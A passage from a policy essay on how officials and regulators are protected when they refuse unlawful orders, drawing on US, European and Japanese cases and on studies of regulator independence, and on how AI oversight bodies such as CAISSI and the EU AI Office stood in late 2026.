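When Rainey complained, the statute protected employees who refused an order that would require them to "violate a law", but he had refused to break a regulation. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissal of his claim in *Timothy Allen Rainey v. Department of State* (2015) because it had no jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit agreed in *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016). The US Supreme Court had recently held that "law" in a neighbouring whistleblower provision did not include regulations, and the Federal Circuit considered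 itself bound to read the word the same way. The Supreme Court declined to hear Rainey's case in December 2016.

This left a large gap for regulators. Statutes on technical subjects often state a general aim and leave thresholds, test methods and deadlines to regulations. An official at an AI regulator who refused an order to ignore one of those regulations could have had no protection, even though the regulator existed to enforce it.

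Congress closed the gap in June 2017 with the Follow the Rules Act, too late to help Rainey. The provision, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), now covers orders that would require an employee to violate "a law, rule, or regulation". But while the section on whistleblowing protects disclosures that an employee "reasonably believes" show wrongdoing, the section on refusal has no such wording. An official who refuses in good faith but misreads the regulation may therefore have no protection. The refusal provision also excludes posts that the government exempts from the normal hiring rules because they involve making policy, the same description that Schedule Policy/Career relies on.

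The table applies each set of rules to the order to clear the failed model by Friday.

| System | When the official may refuse | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, for prosecutors | The order seems illegal or against conscience | Someone else can carry it out |
| Germany | The act violates human dignity or is a recognisable offence | In other cases the official objects twice, then signs if a higher superior confirms |
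| France | The order is manifestly illegal and seriously harms a public interest | The official must refuse if both conditions hold, and otherwise obey |
| Austria | The caller has no authority, or the act is a crime | Another order that the official thinks unlawful lapses unless the superior writes it down |
| United States | The act would break a law, rule or regulation | The official refuses, and can challenge any punishment later |

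Only the Council of Europe's recommendation gives the official a way out on grounds of conscience.

### Differing professional opinions

Many disagreements in a safety agency are about evidence. For instance, an engineer may think a test was too easy, but the manager who accepts it breaks no law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has a procedure called a differing professional opinion for such cases.

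The employee writes down the disagreement and its possible consequences. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel examines the matter and reports to the manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official and can ask the agency to publish the file. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, lets employees record an objection to a document before managers sign it. Agency policy forbids retaliation against employees who use either procedure.

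Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should close until its operator could show that equipment would withstand earthquakes from newly studied nearby faults. The panel disagreed, his appeal failed in 2014, and the reactors kept running. But other experts and the public could read his argument and the agency's answer.

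Even outside specialists who think Peck was wrong may find the procedure useful, because the agency had to answer him in technical terms. Its main weakness is that the agency reviews itself. The procedure is also slow. A panel that needs months cannot help a tester with a Friday deadline unless the statute suspends the release during the review, which would let one employee hold up a product for months. A short automatic delay, perhaps two weeks, would be a reasonable compromise for models that have failed a test.

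### Why replacement is weaker than a veto

A right to be replaced, unlike a veto, lets an official decline to take part in a decision but not prevent it, because the superior may look for someone else. The Adams case shows that a determined superior can succeed this way. After Sassoon resigned, the Justice Department passed the case to prosecutors in Washington, several of whom also resigned. A veteran prosecutor and senior officials eventually signed the request to dismiss the charges.

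The refusals still had an effect. Sassoon's letter became public and described what she saw as a bargain between Mayor Adams and the government, which Adams denied. Judge Dale Ho accepted that he could not force the department to prosecute. In April 2025 he dismissed the charges permanently, although the department had asked to keep the option of reviving them. He explained that leaving that option open would make it look as though the mayor's freedom depended on cooperating with the government's immigration policy.

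The incentive model can be used to estimate roughly how the minister's incentives change if she can replace an official who refuses. In that model, a clearance was worth 10 units to the minister. If the official had only a 40% chance of complying, the minister's expected benefit was 4, which was below the expected penalty of 5, so the call was not worthwhile. If she can turn to a second tester who is equally likely to comply, the chance that at least one signs is 64%, her expected benefit rises to 6.4, and the call becomes worthwhile. With five testers, the chance is about 92%.

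A record can reverse this. Suppose a written refusal by the first tester raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%. The expected penalty is then 5 units in the 40% of cases where the first tester signs and 15 in the 60% where the tester refuses, an average of 11. That exceeds the expected gain of 6.4, so the minister does not call. The numbers are again invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but a right to refuse offers little protection against a minister with several people to ask if a tester who refuses can be replaced without a record.

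Replacement also suits some tasks better than others. A second official can sign a release decision on the minister's authority, but cannot honestly sign a test result that the first official obtained. A replacement tester should therefore have to repeat the test, and both results should stay in the file.

### The argument for a right to refuse

The case for protecting officials who refuse illegal orders has five steps.

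1. Officials get their powers from the law, and a minister cannot give them a power that the law withholds.
2. An order to break the law therefore has no authority behind it, and the official owes it no obedience.
3. The official may be the last person able to prevent the harm, because courts often rule too late.
4. Few officials will refuse if refusing costs them their jobs.
5. Protecting them does less damage than the unlawful acts it prevents.

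German law accepts the first step but departs from the second, since it requires officials to carry out some unlawful orders once a higher superior has confirmed them. It does so because the official may be mistaken, a hierarchy needs a way to end arguments, and people harmed by the act can still go to court. That reasoning is sound for a wrongly calculated parking fine, which the authority can refund. It is much weaker for the release of a dangerous AI model, because companies and criminals may copy or misuse the model before any court hears the case.

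The fourth step is plausible but not always true, since Rainey and Sassoon both refused without secure protection. The fifth step is a judgement about how often officials would use the right well or misuse it, and the legal texts contain no evidence on this.

The first two steps do not support refusal on grounds of conscience, because the order may be lawful. The argument for allowing such refusal is that people suffer when they must take part in something they believe is gravely wrong, and the state can often spare them with little difficulty by asking a colleague instead. This supports reassigning the task, but not letting one person's conscience decide whether the public may use a product.

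### Who decides what is unlawful

An official who refuses an order as illegal may have a superior who considers it lawful. In the United States, the president has claimed the authority to settle such disagreements within the government. Executive Order 14215, which Donald Trump signed in February 2025, provides that his and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission.

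The order has a legitimate purpose, since a government whose officials each followed their own reading of the law would treat similar companies differently and contradict itself in court. But it creates a problem for the right to refuse. If the attorney general concludes that a safety statute permits a waiver, the White House can tell the tester that clearing the model is lawful by definition.

An executive order cannot amend the Follow the Rules Act. If the agency punishes the tester, a federal appeal court can decide, independently of the attorney general, whether the order to clear the model would have required a breach. The tester can also decline to sign without claiming to speak for the United States. However, the case would normally go first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members may now depend on the president, and the model could be on the market for years before a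 judge ruled.

A better arrangement would let the official's refusal suspend the act for a few days while an independent lawyer or tribunal ruled on it, so that neither side was the final judge. Another option is France's requirement that the illegality be manifest, which limits refusal to cases where a reasonable official could hardly be wrong. But that would leave officials unprotected in the many disputes where the law is less clear, and a government that wants a waiver can usually find a lawyer who thinks it lawful.

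### Elected governments must be able to govern

Voters choose ministers to change things, and unelected civil servants may dislike the changes. If enough officials could refuse orders they opposed, they could defeat a policy that voters had backed in an election. An employee who expected dismissal for poor work might also refuse an order to gain legal protection. The Council of Europe limited its safeguards to exceptional circumstances with such abuses in mind.

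This objection is weak against refusal for illegality, because an elected legislature passed the law the official is upholding. It is stronger against refusal on grounds of conscience, and replacing the official is meant to answer it by letting the minister proceed with a lawful order.

Replacing an official who refuses works only if somebody else can take over. A small AI testing office may have three people who understand a particular kind of dangerous capability, and if all three decline, their refusals amount to a veto. McDowell County had the same difficulty with a task that required much less training. A regulator could prepare by arranging to borrow qualified staff from other agencies or from an allied country's testing institute. It should also set a deadline for finding a replacement, so that nobody can block the decision by prolonging the search.

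### Conscience cuts both ways

A right to refuse on grounds of conscience seems to cover more than the case its supporters tend to picture, in which a brave official stops a dangerous product. If conscience entitles one tester to refuse to clear a model, it seems to entitle another to refuse to investigate a company. The second tester may sincerely believe that AI safety law is the danger, perhaps because it delays a medical system that could save lives. Ladele's objection was as sincere as any, and it affected couples who were entitled to a public service.

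A right to refuse illegal orders largely avoids this problem, because the statute sets the standard regardless of what the official believes. A tester who refuses to enforce a valid safety rule cannot claim that the order to enforce it was illegal.

The fairest way to handle objections of conscience is to let both officials hand over a case but not decide it. The agency should record the reason, so that managers notice if an official who used to work for a company keeps asking to be excused from cases against it. An official who objects to most of the job should move to a different one.

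Equal rights to refuse can still have unequal effects. A tester's refusal to act, like a deadlock on a commission, keeps a model off the market only if the law requires clearance before release. Otherwise it helps the company, which can release the model while the regulator looks for another tester. A legislature that wants caution during that search should therefore require clearance first.

### The dismissal of Susan Monarez

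Susan Monarez lost her post less than a month after the US Senate confirmed her as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC mainly gives advice, but its vaccine recommendations affect what insurers must cover. On 27 August 2025 the health department announced that she was no longer director. Her lawyers replied that she had neither resigned nor heard from the White House. The White House then said it had dismissed her.

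Monarez testified to a Senate committee on 17 September that, at a meeting on 25 August, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told her to commit in advance to approving every recommendation of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, regardless of the evidence. She said he also told her to dismiss without cause the career officials responsible for vaccine policy. She refused both demands and would not resign.

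The government described the dismissal differently. A White House spokesman said Monarez was not aligned with the president's agenda and had refused to resign after telling the department she would. Kennedy had testified to another Senate committee on 4 September, where he denied telling her to approve the recommendations in advance. He said he had asked for her resignation because she answered no when he asked whether she was trustworthy. Monarez disputed this. She said Kennedy told her he could not trust her, and she replied that in that case he could fire her.

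In both accounts, Kennedy wanted her to resign and she refused. The accounts differ on his instructions, and the meeting was private. At the September hearing, a senator said that a recording existed, then withdrew the claim. If Kennedy had been required to put any instructions in writing, the Senate could have checked both accounts against a document.

By Monarez's account, she refused to dismiss career staff without cause and to promise to approve recommendations she had not yet seen. The first looks like refusal for illegality, because civil service law generally requires reasons and notice before an agency dismisses career staff. The second was closer to refusal for conscience or professional judgement, since making the promise may not have broken any specific rule. The distinction made no practical difference, because the president could dismiss her at will and the Follow the Rules Act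 protects few people at her level. The Justice Department likewise dismissed two senior antitrust officials in July 2025, after an internal dispute over the HPE–Juniper merger.

Three senior CDC officials resigned on the day of the announcement. Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy at the health department, became acting director, and in October he approved new vaccine recommendations from the advisory committee.

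## Whether legal independence changes what regulators do

Legal protection seems to change how regulators behave, but the effect is modest and depends heavily on whether a country's politicians generally respect the law. The best evidence comes from statistical studies of central banks and economic regulators. These studies mostly compare the rules that protect an agency's head, and they contain very little about written directives or the right to refuse.

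### Scoring a statute

Researchers compare regulators by scoring each one's statute on a list of rules that should protect a regulator, from 0 (no protection) to 1 (the most), and combining the scores. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced an index of 16 items that later researchers adapted for other regulators. Four of the items concern the head of the bank and can also be used to score a hypothetical AI regulator.

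| Item | Rule at the invented regulator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 6 years | 0.75 |
| Who appoints the head | The cabinet as a whole | 0.25 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.83 |
| Other government posts | Forbidden | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.71 |

Suppose a court then strikes down the limit on dismissal, as the US Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The value for dismissal falls to 0 and the average to 0.50. The four items make up only a fifth of the full index, so the overall score drops by about 0.04 and the regulator's ranking may barely change.

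The score leaves out much of what mattered in the disputes over tenure. Hungary's data protection supervisor would have scored the same the day before the government abolished his office as in his first week. None of the four items covers interim heads, job offers from industry or the engineer who ran the test. Because the score is an average, a strong rule can also offset a weak one. The ban on other government posts adds more to the score than the limit on dismissal, although a minister who wanted a model cleared would worry far more about the limit on dismissal.

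Cukierman and colleagues chose their weights by judgement. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* estimates its weights from data on 175 agencies, treating independence as a hidden trait and calculating how well each rule indicates it. The rule on whether an agency's head may hold other public posts gets a weight of 1.52, and the rule on whether the head can be dismissed gets 0.58. The weights measure how reliably a rule goes together with other protections, not how well it would withstand pressure from a determined minister.

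### Inferring independence from departures

Actual independence is harder to measure, because ministers do not publish their telephone calls. Researchers therefore look at when the heads of regulators leave. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected the dates of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. For each agency they calculated two figures:

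- **Political vulnerability** is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive followed within six months. If an agency lived through four changes of government and got a new head soon after one of them, the figure is 25%.
- **Turnover** is 1 divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays. If heads last five years on average, turnover is 0.2.

A head who leaves soon after an election may have been forced out, or may have wanted to let the new government choose a successor. Hanretty and Koop found that governments rarely dismissed heads and far more often declined to reappoint them. Portugal, for example, did not give the chairman of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, a second term after he had quarrelled with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities.

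The two figures miss some of the clearest cases of pressure. Linda Keen ran Canada's nuclear regulator for seven years before the cabinet demoted her, which gives a turnover of 0.14. The average in the European sample is 0.19, so her agency looks more independent than average. Marcus Bokkerink left the UK's Competition and Markets Authority about six and a half months after the Labour government took office in July 2024, just too late to count. His departure would have been excluded anyway, because he was the chair and the measure covers chief executives.

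Long service is ambiguous too, since a head may last by never displeasing anyone. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served 12 years or more. Eighteen worked at agencies where no change of government had led to a quick change of head, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. That is reassuring, although a biography would rarely mention a decision the head had quietly dropped.

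### Central banks

Central banks are convenient to study because the inflation rate is an obvious measure of their success. Cukierman and colleagues compared 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. In the 21 industrial countries, higher scores on an index of legal independence went with lower inflation. They estimated that a score half a point higher, roughly the gap between Norway and West Germany in the 1980s, went with annual inflation about 3 percentage points lower.

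In the 51 developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but the turnover of governors did. The estimate implies that a country with 10% inflation would have had about 21% if it had changed its governor every two years instead of every five. Argentina's legal score was above the median, and its law set a four-year term. But by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about a year on average. Across the whole sample, the length of the legal term explained very little of how long governors stayed.

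The result for industrial countries supports protected tenure less than it first appears to, because it came from a different part of the index. Limits on how much the central bank may lend to the government make up half the index's weight, and those limits produced the result. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor made no significant contribution of their own. If anything, the finding favours removing a power altogether. A governor whom the law forbids to lend can cite that law when refusing the finance minister, and a safety threshold written into a statute might help an AI regulator refuse in the same way.

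### Where a reform has room to work

Governments sometimes pass a law granting independence and then behave as they did before. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) that such reforms should matter most where politicians face moderate constraints. A reform has less abuse to prevent where courts, parliaments and voters already restrain politicians, and politicians can ignore it where almost nothing restrains them. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, which did little to restrain its later monetary policy.

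Their data partly support this. Central bank reform was associated with lower inflation in countries with moderate constraints, and apparently had no effect in those with the strongest constraints. It is less certain that the effect differed between countries with moderate constraints and those with the weakest, because the statistical tests generally could not rule out the same effect in both.

The same researchers describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool use another instead. In the 1970s a Colombian president, Misael Pastrana, could have the central bank give cheap credit to chosen firms and sectors. When Ernesto Samper wanted to buy support in the 1990s, the bank was independent, so he relied more on public-sector wages and military spending. Government spending also tended to rise after reform in the middling countries, though this result is less robust than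 the one on inflation.

Secure tenure would appear to work in a study that looked only at dismissals, even if a minister put pressure on the regulator through its budget or its next appointment instead.

### Regulators in Western Europe

Central banks are unusual, and the findings for other regulators are less clear-cut. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores the degree to which each regulator belongs to a category such as "independent in practice". The method is suited to testing whether legal protection is necessary for independence in practice, meaning that no regulator is independent without it, or sufficient, meaning that every well-protected regulator is independent.

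Regulators' legal independence did not always match their independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report that Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while its financial regulator seemed less so. Both answered to the same governments, so national habits cannot be the whole explanation. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians. So did agencies with strong legal protection in political systems where several parties or institutions had to agree before anyone could act against the agency.

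The law could still help. Seat belts are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but they improve the odds. Finding out whether legal protection also improves the odds requires comparing averages across more than the 16 regulators in that comparison.

Hanretty and Koop's study of 87 agencies is a better test. After allowing for the rule of law and the number of parties whose agreement a government needs, they found that agencies with more legal protection were significantly more independent in practice. The effect was modest, and they estimated that a typical difference in the rule of law mattered about twice as much. They also calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-highest score for legal protection in the sample.

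This result is tentative for two reasons. When the researchers counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of the law narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance. And without adjustments for other factors, legal and actual independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences between countries may hide a real effect in the unadjusted data, but the evidence for that effect depends on the statistical model.

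### Whether independent regulators decide better

A regulator could be independent of ministers and still make bad decisions. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) therefore studied the quality of decisions by competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They used quality ratings from a private company, Global Competition Review. The ratings draw on expert opinion and other data, and cover matters such as an authority's legal and economic analysis.

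Authorities with more legal independence got better ratings, as did those with more staff, wider powers or a more capable civil service around them. A duty to report and explain decisions to politicians did not improve the ratings, although the researchers had expected it to. This need not count against a written-directive rule, because that rule makes the minister explain herself to others.

Of all these studies, this one comes closest to addressing how a regulator handles a case. Its weakness is that it relies on expert ratings. Experts may rate an authority highly partly because they know it is independent, and good technical analysis does not guarantee that an authority will act against a politically connected firm.

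### Which way the cause runs

All these results are hard to interpret because countries that respect independence may also be the ones that legislate for it. If so, the law and the good behaviour have a common source, and copying the law elsewhere would achieve little. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports that critics raise this objection, arguing that a desire for stability may itself lead a country to set up an independent central bank.

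Poor results can also reduce independence. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but also that high inflation predicted frequent changes of governor. A bank that fails to control prices loses public respect, which makes its governor easier to replace. Similarly, a safety regulator's lack of independence might help cause an accident that then leads it to lose what independence it had.

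The bias can also make legal protection look weaker than it is. Gilardi and Maggetti's figures give German and Austrian regulators low scores for legal independence on the whole, and Irish and Italian ones high scores. Legislators may see no need to forbid interference where ministers rarely attempt it, and may write stricter rules where there is a history of it. This may be why Hanretty and Koop found so little effect before they adjusted for the rule of law.

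Comparing a country before and after a reform helps separate the reform's effect from that of political culture, which changes slowly. But governments often make several reforms around the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. When Argentina made its central bank independent, it had recently tied its currency to the dollar, and inflation was already falling. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

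*Slaughter* might eventually provide a cleaner test, because a court removed protection from many agencies at once and Congress did not choose the timing. Researchers could compare those agencies with the Federal Reserve or with state regulators. But President Trump had begun dismissing commissioners more than a year before the ruling, so researchers would need to define the "before" period carefully.

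### From inflation to safety

Results on central banks apply only partly to safety regulators. The argument about promises applies to both, but everyone can see inflation within months, whereas neither the public nor researchers have a monthly figure for disasters prevented. A lax safety regulator may therefore look successful for decades before an accident happens.

Central bank indices measure distance from the government, but a safety regulator also faces pressure from the companies whose products it allows or blocks. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* found that European regulators were well insulated from politicians, but the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. Most senior staff had not moved between the regulator and the industry, and in some countries regulators and companies fought in court. A high score for political independence is little evidence of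 independence from industry, as Japan's experience showed.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Two public bodies had overseen the safety of the plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected plants but was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guidelines and checked the agency's work. It was separate from the ministry, and the prime minister appointed its five members with parliament's consent.

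In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's own commission of inquiry called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but did not order it to act. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

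An index would probably have scored the Nuclear Safety Commission well above the agency, because the commission was outside the ministry that promoted the industry, but it still let the companies supply its reasons. Stronger protection from dismissal would not have changed that, because there is no sign in this episode that its members wanted to resist.

In June 2012, shortly before the inquiry reported, the Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses, and can dismiss them only on stated grounds. As a rule, its staff may not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The reform also gave the authority power to apply new safety standards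 to existing reactors.

The new body has behaved differently. In 2013 it issued stricter standards that operators had to meet before restarting their reactors. In November 2024 it refused to approve a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor at Tsuruga.

But the industry and the government could still put pressure on the authority in other ways. The industry complained that Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who led the earthquake reviews, was too strict. His term ended after two years, in 2014, because the government had given some of the first commissioners shorter terms so that they would not all leave at once. One of the two new commissioners that year was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for new rules that fitted the government's plan to let reactors run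 for more than 60 years. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. The authority's staff had discussed the change privately with the economy ministry before the commissioners took it up in public.

It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from tenure, because the public had also turned against nuclear power, the standards were new, and the regulator had gained powers its predecessors lacked. Almost every reactor was also idle, so operators needed approval before they could earn anything, and delay kept the reactors shut down. The case still shows that separating a regulator from the industry takes rules on staff careers and contacts with companies, as well as a secure term for the head.

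### Evidence on written directives and refusal

Evidence on tenure is much stronger than evidence on written directives or the right to refuse. Neither Cukierman and colleagues' index nor the one Hanretty and Koop used has an item for either of these safeguards. The closest item, in Cukierman and colleagues' index, covers disagreements between a central bank and the government. A bank gets 0.20 if the government can overrule it only through a proper procedure that may let the bank protest, and 0 if the government can overrule it unconditionally. Cukierman and colleagues tested this item only in combination with other rules on policy-making, and the combined measure did not significantly help explain inflation in the industrial countries.

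Counts of ministerial directions in the UK leave out every case in which an official's request for a direction changed the minister's mind. Evidence on refusal comes mostly from cases that became public, such as Danielle Sassoon's, so refusals that stayed private are missing too.

A regulator could fill part of this gap by recording each time an official asked for an instruction in writing, and whether the person giving it then confirmed, changed or dropped it. Researchers could then count how many instructions were changed or dropped after such a request. They would still have to work out how many people had stopped giving instructions because they expected to be asked to put them in writing.

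## How AI oversight bodies are protected in 2026

None of the main public bodies that test or supervise frontier AI has all three safeguards. CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, is among the least protected and has had at least three heads since April. The EU's AI Office can act against companies, and its staff can insist on written orders, but it is part of the European Commission and has no independence of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, is part of a ministry. The elected attorneys general of American states have the most secure tenure, as a governor cannot simply dismiss them.

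The table shows the position in December 2026, with one proposed post in the last row.

| Body | Part of | Power over companies | Protected tenure | Written-directive rule | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | None | None for the director | None | Illegal orders, under general federal law |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can inspect, restrict and fine | None for the head's post | Yes, once an official objects | Manifestly illegal orders and breaches of safety standards |
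| National authorities under the EU's AI Act | Each member state | Can inspect and fine | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry | None | None for the head's post | Only for spending | None, beyond a right to complain |
| California's attorney general | Separately elected | Can sue for penalties | Four-year elected term | None in the AI law | Illegal orders, under state employment law |
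| New York's AI office | State financial regulator | Can assess developers, while the attorney general sues | None in the AI law | None in the AI law | None in the AI law |
| Under secretary in the FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | Would make rules and license auditors | None in the appointment clause | None in the rulemaking clauses | None in the rulemaking clauses |

### CAISSI's changes of leadership

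The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which moved the emphasis away from safety, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute (Arnold & Porter, *What’s In A Name?*, 2026), but the centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

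CAISSI lacks the independence of an EU data protection authority, although Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, whose head answers to the commerce secretary. It has had no statute of its own, so no law sets its director's term or limits the grounds for dismissal. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and CAISSI cannot stop a release.

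In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the government confirmed his departure on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also been acting director.

The Associated Press gives no reason for either departure, so neither departure is evidence that anyone lost the job over a test result. A for-cause removal rule would at least have required the government to give a reason for the April dismissal, but it could not have kept Fall from leaving.

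An acting CAISI director who already runs NIST does not need to be appointed permanently, unlike the interim chair of the UK's competition authority. But that director also has to look after NIST, a much larger agency, and may not want to damage its relations with the White House over one report.

### The reports that stopped

CAISSI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped, and in November it still had not resumed, according to the Associated Press.

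The right to refuse under the Follow the Rules Act is little help here, because CAISSI has no statutory threshold to enforce and no evident legal duty to publish. An order to write a false result might well be illegal, because federal criminal law prohibits knowingly false statements in government business, but an order to keep a true result private is probably legal. The minister's office in the hypothetical case could ask a body like CAISSI not to publish, without asking the tester to change anything.

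Instructions about how to test can also influence a result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. If an agent has to book a flight, a test that checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake along the way. A manager might tell testers to check only the booking to save money or to protect the company, and the instruction would look the same either way. A published test plan, fixed before testing starts, would make a late change easier to notice.

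### Reporting to the White House

The evidence that CAISSI now reports to the White House is weaker than the evidence for the departures. It comes from two former government officials who knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. They told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal and that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to follow it. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that CAISSI already reports to the White House, and the article does not name the White House office.

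The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that it could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but the article contains no example of a changed finding.

Even so, an informal arrangement would be a poor one because it could bypass the commerce secretary and leave no record of who asked for what. The Austrian chancellor's right to information, which the EU's Court of Justice found too broad, was at least in a statute. A log of contacts between CAISSI and the White House would let Congress check whether anyone had asked for more than information.

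Others think that closeness to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. If no senior official listens to the centre, it may find a dangerous flaw and achieve nothing. The White House can also make other agencies cooperate and persuade a reluctant company to hand over its model.

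But a written agreement could provide most of those benefits. It could give the president's staff every report as soon as CAISSI finished it, without letting them comment on the findings beforehand. If the contacts stay off the record, CAISSI will struggle to prove that the White House did not influence a favourable report.

Some testing is also moving to the intelligence services. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency (NSA) is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA has technical staff and secure facilities that a small civilian centre would find hard to match. However, it keeps much of its work secret, so the public would be even less likely to learn that a model had failed.

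### Stopping a release without an AI regulator

In June 2026, the White House restricted access to AI models without using an AI regulator. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House was concerned about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. It invoked export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. Anthropic then cut off all its users rather than risk breaking the order.

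Export controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and a company may find it hard to verify every user's nationality. An order restricting foreign users can therefore cause Americans to lose access to a model too.

The restriction may have been justified, and the Forum's account gives no motive other than security. The usual worry about pressure on regulators, as in the hypothetical telephone call, is that a government will want to release a model that failed its test. In this case, the government limited access to a model without needing a regulator to find that it had failed one. A government could use the same power against a company it disliked. The company would have fewer ways to challenge the decision, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that Act's ordinary rules on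 court review.

None of the three safeguards would have helped much, because they protect an official who has to make or sign a decision. A statute could deal with the problem more directly by requiring a written technical finding before the government restricts a particular model, except for a short period in an emergency.

In June, the White House also set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. A company can decline a review, but it now knows the government may be able to restrict its model by other means, which gives it a reason to accept.

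### What the Super Intelligence Force has changed

By early December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force had changed who coordinates federal AI policy, but nothing made public had given it power to approve or stop a model. Trump announced the group on 4 October, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the group reports to him and his chief of staff, and the announcement set out no authority or oversight duties. The government had not given the group a role in enforcing the accord either.

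The group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. The report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the group.

Its four leaders already have considerable power in their main jobs. Jay Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that their involvement shows a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

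Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate AI companies under competition and consumer law. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him at will. He now also helps lead a group whose stated purpose includes keeping the United States ahead in AI, so he may have to investigate companies whose success he is supposed to support.

Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which administers the rules on federal employment, including the new category of career posts that lack the usual protection from dismissal. He was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes. The staff who test technology companies' models have an interest in knowing how he separates his current role from his former one, though a past job does not prove bias and his knowledge of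 those companies may be useful.

On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a statement about frontier models and cryptography, the methods that keep digital communications secret (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). CAISSI was not one of the issuers. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some cryptography in use, and the agencies and the companies assessed these discoveries together. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

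The statement does not identify the affected systems, perhaps because naming them would help attackers. But this means outsiders have to take on trust a reassuring conclusion that the companies concerned helped to reach.

### The states

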